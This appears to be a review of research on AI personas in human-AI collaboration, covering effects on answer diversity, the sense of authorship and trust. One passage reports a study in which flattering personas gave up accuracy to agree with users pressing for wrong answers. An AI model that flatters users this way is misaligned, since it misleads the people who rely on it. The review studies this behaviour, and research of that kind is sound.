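$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}$$

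where $D_H$ is the average distance between two unaided answers, $D_A$ between two assisted answers, and $D_{HA}$ between one of each. The last term means that diversity can peak when only some people use the assistant, because assisted and unaided answers also differ from each other. The researchers calculated these curves by mixing answers from separate groups. As a check, they let 150 more people choose whether to accept help with the hypotheses, and diversity came out close to what mixing predicted.

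Each persona was a single line, such as a crime-novel enthusiast living in Washington. The rest of the prompt was the same with and without a persona and asked for as much creativity as possible. The persona settings also drew on five models instead of one. To separate the effect of the personas from that of the extra models, Nguyen and colleagues first compared answers from one model, Qwen3, with and without personas, and then added the other four models. The table gives the change in diversity as a percentage of the diversity of unaided human answers.

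| Who did what | Hypotheses: personas | Hypotheses: more models | Stories: personas | Stories: more models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User copies the AI's answer (simulated) | 23.8 | 20.0 | 31.1 | 15.1 |
| AI drafts, person finalises | 7.6 | −3.2 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Person drafts, AI finalises | 1.8 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Person supplies ideas, AI writes | 5.5 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| AI supplies ideas, person writes | 0.4 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 |

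The first row is another test of models alone. As in the earlier tests, giving each session a different persona made the answers more varied. Most of that gain disappeared once people contributed. When they wrote the answers themselves from the AI's ideas, personas increased variety by less than 1 percent. Answers that people wrote from the plain model's ideas were already about as varied as unaided ones, so personas had little to add. People's different knowledge and habits seem to make their answers varied, as personas do for a model alone.

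The smaller figures are uncertain because about 50 answers were split among five models, leaving roughly ten Qwen3 answers per task for each comparison, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. Two rows for the stories are also identical, which may be a copying error. The contrast between copying and writing is too large for these problems to explain, but it applies only to diversity, since the researchers did not separate the personas' effect on quality.

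Wan and Kalman (2025) adapted Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which a GPT model's plot ideas made people's stories more alike, but took the plots from ten different personas. They conclude, in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, that diverse personas can reduce this effect. In 97 stories, the average similarity to the group's centre was 90.6 for people without AI, 90.1 for those offered one plot and 90.2 for those offered up to five. None of these differences was significant.

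No group in this experiment received plots written without personas, so the evidence that personas prevented convergence comes from a comparison with Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The personas' plots came in lists of 31, while Wan and Kalman ran the original prompt 30 separate times. Terwiesch and colleagues found that long lists can be more varied than separate answers to the same prompt. Here, even plots from a single persona were less alike (87.4) than plots from the original prompt (91.0). The list format, or the newer model that wrote the lists, may explain much of the improvement.

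### Trust and the sense of authorship

Personas can affect how users feel about the work more clearly than they affect the work itself. In the library experiment, students who worked with Taylor and Alex agreed less that they had come up with the solution themselves, at 3.56 out of 5 compared with 4.07 in the control group, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They produced about as many ideas as the control group.

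Presenting the assistant as a coach does not seem to protect a writer's sense of ownership. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, gave 176 people three things to write. They wrote an email unaided, received generic AI suggestions while drafting a proposal, and worked on a cover letter with "Emma", an AI coach for style and tone. Compared with the email, the sense of ownership fell by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale with the generic suggestions and by 0.85 with Emma. The small difference between the two may not come from the coach role, because each kind of help was used for a different kind of document.

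Matching the writer's own style worked better. A random half of the participants received suggestions adapted to a sample of their earlier writing. This raised ownership by 0.43 points and left quality almost unchanged (−0.01), even though these participants put more of the AI's text into their drafts.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that people's trust in an assistant did not match its results. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three personas or no persona prompt. An "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement, while two flattering ones put agreement first to different degrees. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9 percent with the objective persona, 59.6 percent with no persona and 8.7 percent with the more flattering one. In the experiments with people, 200 discussed political topics with the assistant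 and 198 used its feedback to revise emails. Both groups nevertheless rated the objective persona as less respectful and satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than no persona.

The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between personas, though with about 50 writers per persona, the study could have missed a small effect. The personas consisted of instructions about when to agree and had hardly any character, so the ratings reflect how people react to disagreement more than how they react to a role.

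Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, paired 1,258 people with a GPT-4o agent to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent's prompt randomly set each of the Big Five personality traits to high or low, while the model and task stayed the same. Other people rated the 7,266 ads. On average, a conscientious agent lowered the quality of the text and an extraverted one raised it. Pairing extraverted users with a conscientious agent had the largest effect of any pairing, making their ads worse by 0.39 standard deviations.

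Every agent in the experiment had an assigned personality, so the experiment can't show that any of these personas was better than none. But it does show that a persona can change the work without users noticing. No pairing reliably changed how people rated the teamwork, so a company could not have used those ratings to find out which pairings were making its ads worse.
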